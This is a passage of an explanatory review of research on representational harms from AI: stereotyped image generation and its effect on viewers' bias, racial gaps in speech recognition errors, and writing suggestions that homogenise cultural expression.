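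Half of the participants then looked at Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men. They saw three pictures at a time for 1.5 seconds, 100 times. The other 50 looked at fractals, which are abstract patterns. Everyone then made the 100 choices again.

People who had seen the generated managers chose white men 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. In the control group, the figure fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The pictures therefore made a difference of about 7 percentage points (d = 0.46, or a little under half a standard deviation). The estimate is rough because each group had only 50 people, and the confidence interval runs from 1 to 13 points. A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task gave similar results.

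*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) reported a different outcome from three studies with 1,881 people. The researchers told participants that they were evaluating a new image generator. Participants picked prompts from a list that included 12 jobs, such as physicist and nurse, and received four pictures for each prompt. In the most stereotyped version, all the physicists were men and all the nurses were women. The counter-stereotypical version reversed this, and a comparison group saw only objects such as books and DVDs. Everyone then took an implicit association test of which gender they linked with brilliance.

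In the first study, a score of zero meant no association, and a positive score meant that people linked brilliance with men. The comparison group averaged 0.20. People who saw the most stereotyped pictures averaged 0.18, and those who saw a milder version, in which at least three of the four pictures fitted the stereotype, averaged 0.15. Both differences from the comparison group could be due to chance. Pictures with equal numbers of women and men had no clear effect either (0.22). Only the counter-stereotypical pictures had a clear effect, lowering the average to 0.10 (d = 0.29).

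The next two studies gave little support for that reduction. In the second study, people who saw counter-stereotypical pictures scored 0.11, which was lower than the 0.18 of people who took the test without seeing any pictures, but not significantly lower than the 0.15 of people who saw only objects. In the third study they scored 0.17, against 0.14 for the comparison group. Compared with people who saw objects, the simple average reduction across the three studies is about 0.11 standard deviations, and this could also be due to chance.

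Sim and colleagues ran the third study in February 2025, shortly after the US presidential inauguration, and suggest that news about diversity and AI may have worn participants out. This is possible, but they could not test it. Their finding that stereotyped pictures did not raise bias comes from the first study alone. It is reasonably precise, since the confidence interval for the most stereotyped pictures rules out an increase of more than about 0.16 standard deviations.

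### Why the results might differ

The experiments differ in which jobs they used, how many pictures people saw and what the researchers measured afterwards.

| Experiment | Jobs | Pictures | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | Mostly familiar | Eight for each job | Estimated share of women in the job | Small shift towards the pictures |
| Guilbeault and colleagues | Mostly familiar | Participants' own searches for 22 jobs | Gender linked with the job | Slightly stronger associations |
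| Vlasceanu and Amodio | Unfamiliar | One page for each job | Typical worker and hiring choice | Large shift |
| Glickman and Sharot | One familiar job | 300 brief views | Person most likely to do the job | White men chosen about 7 points more often |
| Sim and colleagues | 12 familiar jobs | Four for each job | Speed of linking men with brilliance | No increase from stereotyped pictures |

Vlasceanu and Amodio probably found such large effects because the jobs were unfamiliar and their participants had only the pictures to judge by. Most people, by contrast, have met a nurse and already have a view about who becomes one. But financial managers and physicists are both familiar, so familiarity can't explain why Glickman and Sharot found an effect and Sim and colleagues did not.

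The choice of measure is a better explanation. Glickman and Sharot showed people pictures of financial managers and then asked about financial managers, whereas Sim and colleagues showed people pictures of physicists and nurses and then measured a much broader idea about brilliance. Someone could learn from the pictures that most physicists are men without becoming more convinced that men are brilliant. Sim and colleagues also asked participants directly about men, women and genius, and the pictures had no clear effect on those answers either, so their use of an implicit test doesn't fully explain the difference.

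Asking people about the job in the pictures may not show whether their views about who should manage money have changed. After 300 views of mostly white male managers, they may click on a white man because the pictures are fresh in their minds or because they can guess what the researchers expect.

Sim and colleagues also suggest that a few more male physicists made no difference because people already associated men with brilliance. The experiment with 130 people and obscure trades fits this explanation, since pages showing mostly men barely changed participants' initial assumptions. In Vlasceanu and Amodio's next experiment, however, similar pages made the 137 participants more likely to think of a man. Glickman and Sharot's participants also started with a clear bias, choosing white men about twice as often as chance would predict, and the pictures still increased that bias.

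Written advice can also strengthen an existing bias. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) asked 782 people in four experiments to choose character traits for strangers based on their faces. Participants tended to choose stereotypically male traits for men and female ones for women, and did so even more after receiving stereotyped recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. Counter-stereotypical recommendations reversed the bias. Recommending an answer influences people much more strongly than showing them a picture, but the experiments show that people who start with a stereotype can move further in the same direction.

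The amount of exposure may also matter. Sim and colleagues showed people four pictures of each job, while Glickman and Sharot showed them hundreds of views of a single job. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, people estimated the movement of dots on a screen alongside a biased algorithm, and their estimates became more biased with each block of trials. Sim and colleagues also found that people who used image generators more often held more sexist views. Seeing many stereotyped pictures might cause this, but sexist people may instead be more likely to use image generators often.

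*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2025) provides evidence that generated pictures can affect broader attitudes. In a preregistered experiment, AI-generated faces increased people's racial and gender biases when the selection was not inclusive and reduced them when it was. This conflicts with the result for stereotyped pictures in Sim and colleagues' first study. The safest conclusion is that pictures can change people's ideas about who does a particular job, at least briefly and especially if they know little about the job. Whether the pictures also change broader attitudes towards women is still in dispute.

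### Users' reactions and the effect of labels

Generated pictures can upset the people they misrepresent even if nobody else's beliefs change. Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024), in *I don't see myself represented here at all*, gave 133 people 50 Stable Diffusion pictures of "a person" and asked them to rank 20 by how well each matched their expectations. The researchers also calculated how closely each picture resembled the others, to find those most typical of the generator's output. Of the 74 people who ranked the third most typical picture, 39 put it last.

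The researchers then interviewed 14 Stable Diffusion users from around the world about pictures of people who shared their nationality or gender. Interviewees described stereotyping, erasure and dehumanising images, which angered some of them. People from marginalised groups, such as people of colour in the United States and nonbinary or transgender people, reported most of the harm.

This is experiential harm, and interviews are a good way to find out what it is like. Fourteen interviews can't show how common it is, and Ghosh and colleagues do not treat any interviewee as a spokesperson for a country or culture. The pictures also showed people in general rather than people in particular jobs, so a woman who works as an engineer might have different complaints about a page of male engineers.

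One experiment gives little reason to expect that companies can limit the effects of AI-generated pictures or text by telling users that they come from AI. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) asked 122 Spanish speakers to rate gender-biased statements, such as "Men suppress their feelings", from Google's autocomplete function, which suggests ways to finish a search. They mixed these with factual statements by human writers, such as that women tend to hold fewer positions of power.

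In one condition, the researchers told participants that some of the statements came from AI, without saying which. This did not significantly change how much people agreed with the autocomplete statements or how long they took to respond. In both conditions, the typical rating for these statements was 3 out of 5, which is neutral. Serrano and colleagues suggest that people may examine AI-generated content less carefully than human writing. Their results don't establish this, because we would also expect a vague warning to make no difference if people judged every statement on its content. They also didn't test whether reading the suggestions made anyone more biased.

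AlDahoul and colleagues found that AI-generated faces affected people's biases whether or not the pictures were labeled as AI-generated. A label could even increase bias if people trust software more than each other. In one of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people adopted a model's bias more readily when they knew its answers came from AI than when they thought the answers came from another person.

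### A worked example of the loop

None of these experiments followed the whole cycle from society to pictures and back. Glickman and Sharot came closest, using a task unrelated to jobs. Fifty people looked at groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy on average. They answered "more sad" 53% of the time, although the correct figure was 50%. A model trained on their answers chose "more sad" 65% of the time. The human answers were inconsistent, so favouring the more common answer helped the model predict them.

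A new group of people then did the task, and on each trial they saw the model's answer after giving their own. The share of "more sad" answers they gave before seeing the model's rose from 50% to 56% on average, and to 61% in the last block of trials. When people saw other people's answers instead, their bias did not grow. The researchers did not close the loop by training another model on the new group's answers.

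A simple calculation shows what could happen over many rounds of hiring. The numbers are invented, and the search engine in the example is perfectly accurate. If women hold a share *w* of the jobs in some occupation, they appear in exactly that share of the pictures. Employers see the pictures and then hire women at this rate:

hiring rate = *b* + *k*(*w* − 0.5)

Here *b* is the rate at which employers would hire women if the pictures showed equal numbers of women and men, and *k* is how strongly the pictures influence employers. For simplicity, each round of hiring replaces the whole workforce, so the hiring rate becomes the next value of *w*.

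Suppose half of the workers are women at first, *b* is 0.45 and *k* is 0.6. In the first round, employers hire 45% women because of their own slight bias. The search engine now shows 45% women, so in the second round employers hire 0.45 + 0.6 × (0.45 − 0.5) = 42%. The share falls to 40.2% and then 39.1% in the next two rounds, and eventually settles at 37.5%.

The long-run result follows from the gap *g* between women's share and one half. In each round, the new gap equals the employers' own bias, 0.5 − *b*, plus *k* times the old gap. The gap therefore stops changing when

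*g* = (0.5 − *b*) + *kg*

which gives

*g* = (0.5 − *b*) / (1 − *k*) = 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125

A bias of 5 percentage points has become a gap of 12.5 points, even though every page of search results was accurate. If only some of the workers left each year, the gap would take longer to reach the same size.

If employers have no bias of their own, *b* is 0.5 and the long-run gap is zero. An occupation that starts with 30% women would move to 38%, then 42.8%, and gradually approach one half. In this example, accurate pictures can worsen a hiring bias and slow down progress, but they can't sustain a gap by themselves as long as *k* is below 1.

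How much the bias grows therefore depends heavily on *k*. In Vlasceanu and Amodio's experiment, raising the share of women in the pictures from 10% to 50% raised the share of women chosen by about 25 points, which gives a *k* of roughly 0.6. If employers followed pictures only as much as Kay and colleagues' participants did when estimating the share of women in a job, *k* would be about 0.07, and the 5-point bias would grow to just 5.4 points. Employers who are filling a familiar job and have CVs in front of them are probably closer to the lower figure.

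The example also leaves out many other influences on the gap. Women may decide not to apply for a job that seems to be for men, which would widen the gap, while anti-discrimination laws might narrow it. Computer scientists have developed more general models of predictions that change the outcomes they predict, but these also require realistic estimates of how strongly people respond.

### What should a search for "CEO" show?

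The result of the balanced-data test depends on what counts as balanced. If the pictures match the real share of women in the job, the loop can continue, as in the example. If they show equal numbers of women and men, employers always see 50% women, and the gap stays at 5 points, all of it from the employers' own bias. A search engine that exaggerated the real gap by a fifth would widen it to nearly 18 points.

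Many users prefer accurate proportions to equal numbers, even though equal numbers seem safer. When Sim and colleagues asked 525 people which policy they preferred for image generators, 44% chose accurate proportions, 32% chose equal numbers, 4% chose counter-stereotypical pictures and 1.3% chose exaggerated ones, while 18% said that it didn't matter. Women were more likely to favour equal numbers if they had just seen equal or counter-stereotypical pictures, but men's preferences did not change.

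Preferences may also depend on the subject. Equal numbers can be reasonable in generic pictures of engineers but misleading in a historical scene, as Google found in 2024 when its Gemini model added diversity where it didn't belong. Kay and colleagues take no position on what designers should do, but Sean Munson, a coauthor, told the University of Washington that he wanted designers to be "making conscious choices" about the consequences.

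Even balanced search results would not stop people from choosing stereotyped pictures. Kay and colleagues asked participants to pick one picture from a page of results for a business presentation. Participants were more likely to choose someone of the gender that dominated the job, even after the researchers allowed for differences in how professional, competent or attractive the people looked. Such choices can affect later searches, because many of the pictures on Google come from ordinary users. Guilbeault and colleagues found that personal blogs were the most common source, ahead of business, news and stock photo sites. If bloggers choose pictures in the same way, a search engine that starts by showing equal numbers of men and women will have to keep correcting for the pictures its users publish.

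## Speech recognition that mishears some speakers

*Speech Recognition Tech Is Yet Another Example of Bias*, in Scientific American, describes its writer's experience with Siri, Apple's voice assistant. She pronounces her name "Clow-dia", and Siri failed to recognise it three times. When she gave up and used the American pronunciation, "Claw-dee-ah", Siri recognised it. She has since stopped using Siri.

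Speech recognition software sometimes writes the wrong word, or a voice assistant replies that it didn't understand. Most of these mistakes contain nothing insulting, but they can still feel like a judgement on the speaker, because she learns that the software works for other people and will work for her if she talks the way they do.

That message is familiar to many Black Americans. African American English is a dialect with its own consistent rules of grammar and pronunciation, but schools and employers have often treated it as bad English. In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) describe a 1979 case in which a federal court in Michigan found that a school district had broken the law by failing to recognise the dialect. The school had wrongly placed eleven Black children in special education because teachers and tests underestimated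 their command of English.

### How large the gap is

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Here *S* is the number of words the software replaced with a different word, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added and *N* the number the person said. If someone says "set a timer for thirty seconds" and the software writes "thirteen" instead of "thirty", one word in six is wrong, which gives an error rate of about 17%.

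*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), the best-known comparison of Black and white speakers, tested software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's software had the lowest error rates (27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers) and Apple's had the highest (45% and 23%). Transcripts were more than half wrong, and so arguably useless, for 23% of the recordings of Black speakers and 1.6% of those of white speakers.

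The white speakers all lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so regional accents may explain some of the gap. But errors also rose with the number of dialect features in a recording. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used relatively few, and their median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. When Black and white people said the same words, such as "and my mother was a", the software made about twice as many errors for Black speakers. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the software had more trouble with pronunciation and rhythm than with grammar or vocabulary, probably because its developers had trained it on too few recordings of Black speakers.

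Those figures are now out of date, and newer studies don't provide a direct replacement. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) report average error rates of 20% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers on four commercial systems. But they ran the tests in 2022, with only four speakers from each group, who read single words in a fixed sentence. Transcribing those readings is a very different task from transcribing an interview, so the fall from 35% to 20% for Black speakers doesn't measure progress.

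Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025. In each of eight sets of recordings, they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest error rate. The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight. In one of those two, even the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English had an error rate 10 percentage points higher for that accent than for mainstream American English. Some newer systems were much worse than older ones at particular accents. These results are evidence against the idea that such gaps close by themselves as models grow, but they provide little evidence about the gap between Black and white Americans, because most of the minority accents were second-language accents.

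The most recent evidence on African American English comes from *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026), which tested five systems on 10,036 utterances from 223 Black speakers. It examined two features of the dialect: dropping a final consonant ("tes'" for "test") and leaving out "is" or "are" ("She happy"). Larger or better-trained versions of a system made fewer errors overall, but the effect of the dialect features did not consistently shrink. The study included no white speakers for comparison, but its results show how a gap could persist for years if errors fall for everyone while the dialect continues to cause extra ones. These studies suggest that Black speakers get better transcripts than they did in 2020, but the size of today's gap is uncertain.

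### The same errors for Black and white users

These error rates don't show whether a mistake affects everyone in the same way. Wenzel et al. (2023) tested this in *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* by exposing Black and white people to identical mistakes. They recruited 54 Black and 54 white Americans through Craigslist in five cities. All the participants used voice technology at least several times a week, and the researchers told them they were helping to evaluate a new assistant.

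A researcher simulated the assistant on a Zoom call, keeping the camera off and playing replies in the computer-generated voice of a woman speaking white American English. Participants followed prompts such as asking for the weather. The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to hear five wrong replies out of 14 (35.7%) and the other half to hear one (7.1%). In the error-prone version, the assistant played Adele's "Hello" instead of Lionel Richie's and set a timer for 13 seconds instead of 30. The other three wrong replies were variations on "I didn't understand what you said". The researchers had scripted every mistake, so participants' speech could not have caused any of them.

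Participants then filled in standard psychological questionnaires. Black participants who had heard five wrong replies were more self-conscious, had lower self-esteem and were in a less positive mood than those who had heard one. They also scored lower on collective self-esteem, which measures how people value the groups they belong to. White participants' answers differed little between the two versions. The errors seemed to lower their individual self-esteem, but less than they lowered Black participants'.

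Black participants also rated the assistant lower after five wrong replies (4.46 on average) than after one (5.30), a difference of nearly one standard deviation. White participants rated it slightly higher after five (5.06, compared with 4.77), but this difference could be due to chance.

This is better evidence than a survey could provide, because participants were randomly assigned to hear more or fewer errors. But each of the four combinations of race and error rate had only about 27 people. Wenzel et al. had planned for an effect of 0.69 standard deviations, based on earlier research on microaggressions, and a study this small can easily miss a weaker effect or exaggerate a real one. They had also predicted that Black participants would feel more negative emotions, particularly anxiety, but don't mention such an effect when they summarise their results.

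The setting was also artificial, since participants asked for things they didn't need while a stranger listened. They answered questions straight afterwards, so the experiment can't show how long the effects last. The error rate was based on the 35% that Koenecke and colleagues measured, but that figure counts wrong words, and an assistant can often reply correctly even if it gets a word wrong. Five failures in 14 requests may therefore be worse than most Black users experienced in a session, even in 2020.

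The collective self-esteem result matters most for representational harm because it concerns how people value a group, not only how they feel about themselves. If the errors made Black participants think less of Black people, that would be a pragmatic harm, the kind Wang and colleagues looked for and did not find with mislabelled ovens. However, the published examples from the questionnaire refer to "the social groups I belong to" without naming race, so the lower scores may partly reflect how participants viewed other groups.

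### Changing one's speech for the machine

Mengesha and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, studied speech recognition errors in everyday life. Thirty Black Americans kept a diary for two weeks, recording short videos and answering questions about their use of voice technology. One participant's phone called the wrong person. Another participant dictated a message that came out meaning the opposite of what was intended, which wasted a lot of someone else's time.

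Errors made 77% of participants feel frustrated, about half angry and about a third anxious. Most blamed the technology, for reasons such as its designers not having prepared it for accents or slang, but five of the 30 blamed the way they had spoken. When asked which personal attributes an error brought to mind, six mentioned race and six where they came from. One participant said that the technology was made for "the standard middle-aged white American, which I am not".

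Nearly all of them (28 of 30) had changed how they spoke to be understood. Some spoke more clearly or avoided slang. Two thirds said having to do this bothered them, and five said it made them self-conscious. One woman said it didn't feel inclusive "when I have to change how I speak and who I am". Of the 28 who answered, 15 agreed that they had to change their speech because the technology doesn't understand people of their race, but nine disagreed, eight of them strongly.

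The researchers chose only people who had experienced errors and already blamed them on the way they spoke, so these percentages don't describe Black users in general. There was also no white comparison group, and a white user might also repeat a request slowly and feel annoyed. People often speak louder and more slowly to voice assistants, a style that AIP Publishing (2024) describes as "technology-directed speech". The diaries are more useful for showing what an error can mean to someone who suspects that it has to do with race.

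A larger survey suggests that these experiences persist. For *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects, including Black, Hispanic and Native American people, in Atlanta, Miami Beach and Tucson and on the Gulf Coast between July 2023 and August 2025. Most felt that voice technology did not account for their cultural background. Many knew that developers had not built it with them in mind, but still took its failures as a sign of their own inadequacy.

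Liang and Wassink point to a possible explanation for that combination in research on women of color at work. Clear slights tended to make these women angry at the person responsible, while ambiguous ones, such as being overlooked, led to shame and self-blame. A speech recognition error is usually ambiguous because the user can't tell whether her dialect, a noisy room or bad luck caused it, and the assistant's reply doesn't tell her.

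Users who change how they speak may also make the problem harder to fix. If a company trains its next model on recordings of people using its products, and Black users avoid their usual speech when using them, the recordings will contain less African American English than people speak at home. The company could collect millions more recordings this way and still miss much of the dialect.

### Can a machine commit a microaggression?

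Psychologists use "microaggression" for brief, everyday slights that express hostility or contempt towards people of color, intentionally or not. One common example is a white listener who keeps asking a Black colleague to repeat himself. Each request is trivial, but it can remind him of many earlier ones and of the stereotype that people who talk as he does are less intelligent. Wenzel et al. argue that errors by voice assistants work the same way. Voice assistants also misunderstand white users, but the experience gives those users no reason to think their race is the problem.

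An obvious objection is that software that mishears a Black speaker has no attitude towards him, whereas a colleague who keeps asking him to repeat himself may be impatient or prejudiced. The standard definition includes unintentional slights, so lack of intent doesn't settle the matter. But even an unintentional slight usually reveals something about the person who commits it, such as an unexamined assumption.

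Wenzel et al. avoid this problem by defining microaggressions by the harm they do rather than by the act. They also cite a long line of research showing that people apply social rules, such as politeness, to computers even when they know computers aren't people. So a Black user could react to a white-sounding assistant much as he would to a white stranger. Human attitudes may also contribute to the error, since people at the company decided whose speech to record and how many mistakes were acceptable at launch. The company can therefore be criticized for negligence, which is a different charge from hostility.

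We think intent matters for deciding whom to blame, but not for whether the harm occurs. It is harder to explain why errors affected Black participants more than white participants. Wenzel et al. attribute the difference to a lifetime of being misunderstood by other people. But their Black participants regularly used voice technology and had probably encountered more errors from real assistants than the white participants had, so they may have reacted more strongly because they were tired of being misheard by machines. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If past machine errors are the cause, the stronger reaction should fade after some years of accurate speech recognition, but better software won't remove it if the cause is how people treat Black speakers.

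### What better data would and wouldn't fix

More recordings of African American English would probably reduce the difference in error rates but might not eliminate it. Mojarad and Tang cite research on Irish in which a system trained on equal amounts of each dialect still worked better for some than for others. African American English also varies by region, age and gender, and its slang changes quickly. According to *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a research review, standardised training data often miss this variation, so developers would have to keep updating their models.

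Data alone also can't settle what counts as a correct transcript. If someone says "She happy" and the software writes "She is happy", it has added one word to a two-word sentence, an error rate of 50%. Some speakers might welcome the extra word in an email to their boss, while others might feel that the software had corrected them. Koenecke and colleagues had to make such a choice when they changed "aks" to "ask" in the human transcripts, because none of the five systems ever wrote "aks". Mengesha and colleagues recommend asking Black users how they want software to transcribe their speech.

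Equal error rates would most help people whose words reach an audience through software. In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) showed 207 Americans short clips of talks with either accurate or faulty subtitles. Faulty subtitles led viewers to think less of both the speaker and the talk, and the researchers found no difference between accents in this effect. If that is right, a speaker whose accent causes twice as many errors is judged more harshly only because of the extra errors, and equal error rates would remove that disadvantage.

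But the experiment was a weak test of whether accent matters. The researchers used AI to give each speaker, all South Asian men, either an Indian or an American accent. *Beyond Fairness Metrics* (Kadoma, 2026) reports that listeners in a preliminary test rated the "American" voices only 27 on a scale where 100 was fully American, compared with 18 for the Indian ones. Viewers may have responded similarly to the two accents because they could hear little difference between them.

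For the speakers themselves, equal error rates might still leave unequal harm, as with photo labels. A rough formula separates the two parts:

ratio of harm = ratio of error rates × ratio of harm per error

In 2020 the error rate for Black users was about 1.84 times the rate for white users (35 / 19). If each error hurt a Black user twice as much as a white user (an invented figure, since nobody has measured this), the harm per word would be about 3.7 times as great for Black users. Better data could make the error rates equal, but the harm per word would still be twice as great for Black users.

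The number of errors matters as well as the ratio between groups. If errors became ten times rarer for everybody, Black users would still suffer twice as much harm as white users, but a tenth as much as before. The experiment gives some evidence that rare errors do little damage, since Black participants who heard a single wrong reply rated the assistant no worse than white participants did. The "gorillas" label was different, because even one instance did serious harm. Some harm from speech recognition would remain under the balanced-data test, but more accurate software could make it small.

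Until then, companies could change how assistants respond to their own mistakes. In an earlier experiment that Wenzel et al. describe, users reacted better when an assistant said that it seemed to have made a mistake than when it said "Sorry, I didn't get that". The second reply leaves open whether the user spoke badly, and people who already blame themselves are likely to assume they did. The experiment didn't compare racial groups, so it is unclear whether the first reply would help Black users most.

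## Writing suggestions that change how people write about their own culture

Email programs, word processors and web browsers now offer to finish their users' sentences. A few words appear in grey after the cursor, and the writer can press Tab to accept them or keep typing to ignore them. There is nothing wrong with offering "pizza" after "My favorite food is". The harm that worries researchers arises when someone describing her own culture accepts a phrase that describes it vaguely, or as an outsider would, and sends it out under her own name.

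### Indian and American writers

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans recruited online. Each participant wrote four texts in English of at least 50 words each: one on a favourite food, one on a favourite public figure, one on a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. A random 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans received suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the rest wrote without help.

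The first food the model suggested to Indians was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas, although the researchers had not told it to favour Western culture. It adapted only when the writer's own words supplied an Indian context.

| | Indians | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted in an average task | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text that came from suggestions | 53% | 42% |
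| Average time per text without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per text with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Time saved | 35% | 30% |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Americans benefited more, because Americans wrote more words per second for each suggestion they accepted. But that measure includes words that people typed unaided, so anyone who accepts more suggestions will tend to score lower, even if each one saves just as much time. Time saved is a better measure, and the difference between the two groups in time saved could be due to chance.

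### What happened to the biryani

One Indian participant wrote about biryani, a spiced rice dish with many regional versions. Near the end of the essay, the writer typed "hyderbadi", meaning the version from Hyderabad. The software suggested "biryani is also delicious", and the writer kept the whole phrase. The next sentence began "which has". The writer accepted the suggestion "rich spices", and the sentence ended "and a unique taste".

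The writer named Hyderabad and could have gone on to explain how its biryani differs from others. Instead, the accepted suggestions ended the first sentence with a compliment that would suit any dish and the second with a phrase that would suit most biryanis. An Indian who wrote without suggestions described cooking biryani in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, and serving it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. These were different people, so nobody knows whether the first writer would have given as much detail without suggestions. But pressing Tab takes one keystroke and explaining a recipe takes dozens, so suggestions make the vague version much easier to write.

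Essays about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, differed in a similar way. One participant writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi and honouring cows. Another, writing with AI, mentioned new clothes, gifts and family gatherings, which would also fit Christmas, though the essay included oil lamps and fireworks too. Other essays written with AI were full of detail, such as one about Ugadi, a new year festival, that described offering a special dish to the household's deities before anyone ate. Agarwal and colleagues give examples of such details but don't count them, so it is unclear how much was lost overall.

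There is little evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Three Indians with AI chose sushi as their favourite food, compared with none without it, but the share who chose Christmas hardly differed (14% and 12.5%). Agarwal and colleagues report that 54% of Indians without AI chose an Indian public figure, compared with 44% of those with it. However, the names in their appendix show that 23 of the 36 people in the AI group, or 64%, chose an Indian figure. The 44% seems to come from counting the 16 different Indian names on the list instead of the people who chose them.

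### Measuring whether the essays became more alike

To compare whole essays, the researchers used software to turn each one into an embedding, in this case a list of 3,072 numbers. They then calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of essays on the same topic:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here *a* and *b* are the two lists. The top of the fraction multiplies them number by number and adds up the results, and dividing by the bottom cancels out their overall size. Two essays with the same meaning would score close to 1.

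The average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. The reported significance level (p < 0.001) overstates the certainty of this difference, because the 2,784 pairs without AI came from only 53 people.

A similarity score doesn't show which group's writing changed, so the researchers also compared essays written with AI in each country with essays written without it in the other. Suggestions moved Indians' essays towards Americans' unaided essays (d = 0.22) more than they moved Americans' essays towards Indians' unaided ones (d = 0.12). Both effects are small, and Indians also used more suggested text, which may explain part of the gap. Suggestions also made essays within each country more alike, by about the same amount. Both groups seem to have moved towards the model's usual phrasing,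 which was closer to how the Americans already wrote.

The change went beyond the names of dishes and festivals. A simple program that guessed the writer's country from the leave-request emails was right 83% of the time when people wrote without AI and 60% when they wrote with it, though these figures come from only 118 emails. Corrected grammar doesn't explain the convergence, since errors fell by similar amounts in both groups.

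### Other languages, dialects and newer models

In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) used a similar set-up with 149 people and again found that Indians relied on suggestions more than Americans did. Suggested text made up 44% of Indians' essays and 18% of Americans'. Everyone in the study wrote with AI, so it can't show whether suggestions made the two groups' writing converge.

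Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, on people writing in their own language. 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three emails to an imagined boss: one alone, one with a direct AI draft and one with a deferential AI draft full of apologies and polite requests. The researchers scored each email by counting such markers of deference and indirectness per 100 words. Without AI, Japanese emails scored higher than American ones. The direct draft lowered the Japanese score by 3.7, while the deferential draft raised the American score by 4.9. Drafts that suited the writer's culture changed the scores by about half a point or less.

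This pattern follows almost automatically from how much of the drafts people kept. Draft text made up 87% to 95% of the final emails, so the emails were bound to resemble the drafts, and to differ most from people's usual style when the drafts did. The more important finding is that people edited little, even when a draft didn't sound like them. The researchers had picked the most and least deferential drafts they could get. Since the models wrote more deferentially when prompted in Japanese, a Japanese employee would often receive a draft that better matched their own style.

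If the training data held as much Indian writing as American, the first festival suggested might be Diwali. That would suit many Indians, but someone from Kerala who wanted to write about Onam, the state's harvest festival, would still get the wrong suggestion. Better data would make such mismatches rarer and could make the suggestions more specific, but some harm would remain as long as the software offers everyone the most common phrase.

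AI writing tools may treat a dialect speaker's usual wording as a mistake. Basoah and Cunningham (2025) interviewed and observed 13 Black Americans who use these tools for *Should AI Mimic People?*. Participants liked how the tools improved their writing style but felt that "it wasn't built for us". The tools failed to recognise common names and expressions from African American English, and participants found the corrections hurtful and alienating.

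### Studies that found no convergence

Other controlled experiments have found that AI help makes different people's argumentative essays and short stories more alike, according to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026). Evidence from everyday writing is weaker. One analysis of Reddit had suggested that conservatives' comments became more alike after the release of ChatGPT. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined the six million comments and found that the similarity measure had mostly tracked comment length. The effect disappeared when they compared comments of similar length. They also found no convergence in 575,000 answers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

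This criticism probably doesn't apply to the essays by Indians and Americans, which were of similar length in every group. Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies and saw little risk in one-off comparisons that used a commercial embedding service, as this one did. But their results show that convergence in an experiment, where everyone in the AI group uses the same assistant on the same topic, may not appear on a public forum, where people use different tools or none.

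Another objection is that people can use similar words for different ideas. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) studied code submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data science site. The code's wording had become more alike, but the study found no sign that contestants' approaches had. This is less reassuring for descriptions of culture. A program's wording can change without changing how it solves a problem, but an account of Diwali that leaves out the goddess tells the reader less about the festival.

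### Why writers accept the suggestions

Time pressure is the easiest of the social conditions to see. Agarwal and colleagues paid participants a flat $2. At the average speeds, Indian participants took about 18.6 minutes to write the four texts without suggestions and 12 minutes with them, so suggestions raised their pay for time spent writing from about $6.50 to $10 an hour. Office workers with many emails to answer have a similar reason to accept suggestions.

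The prestige of Western English may matter too. Agarwal and colleagues interpret their results as a form of cultural imperialism, in which one culture's way of writing comes to seem like the only correct one. But their experiment didn't measure prestige, and Indians may have accepted more suggestions because English was a second language for most of them or because they trusted AI more. Language can't fully explain such differences, because when Sakai and colleagues offered drafts in people's own languages, 97% of Japanese participants requested both drafts, compared with 64% of Americans. Some of the Americans who requested neither said they wanted to sound genuine or didn't trust AI with delicate matters.

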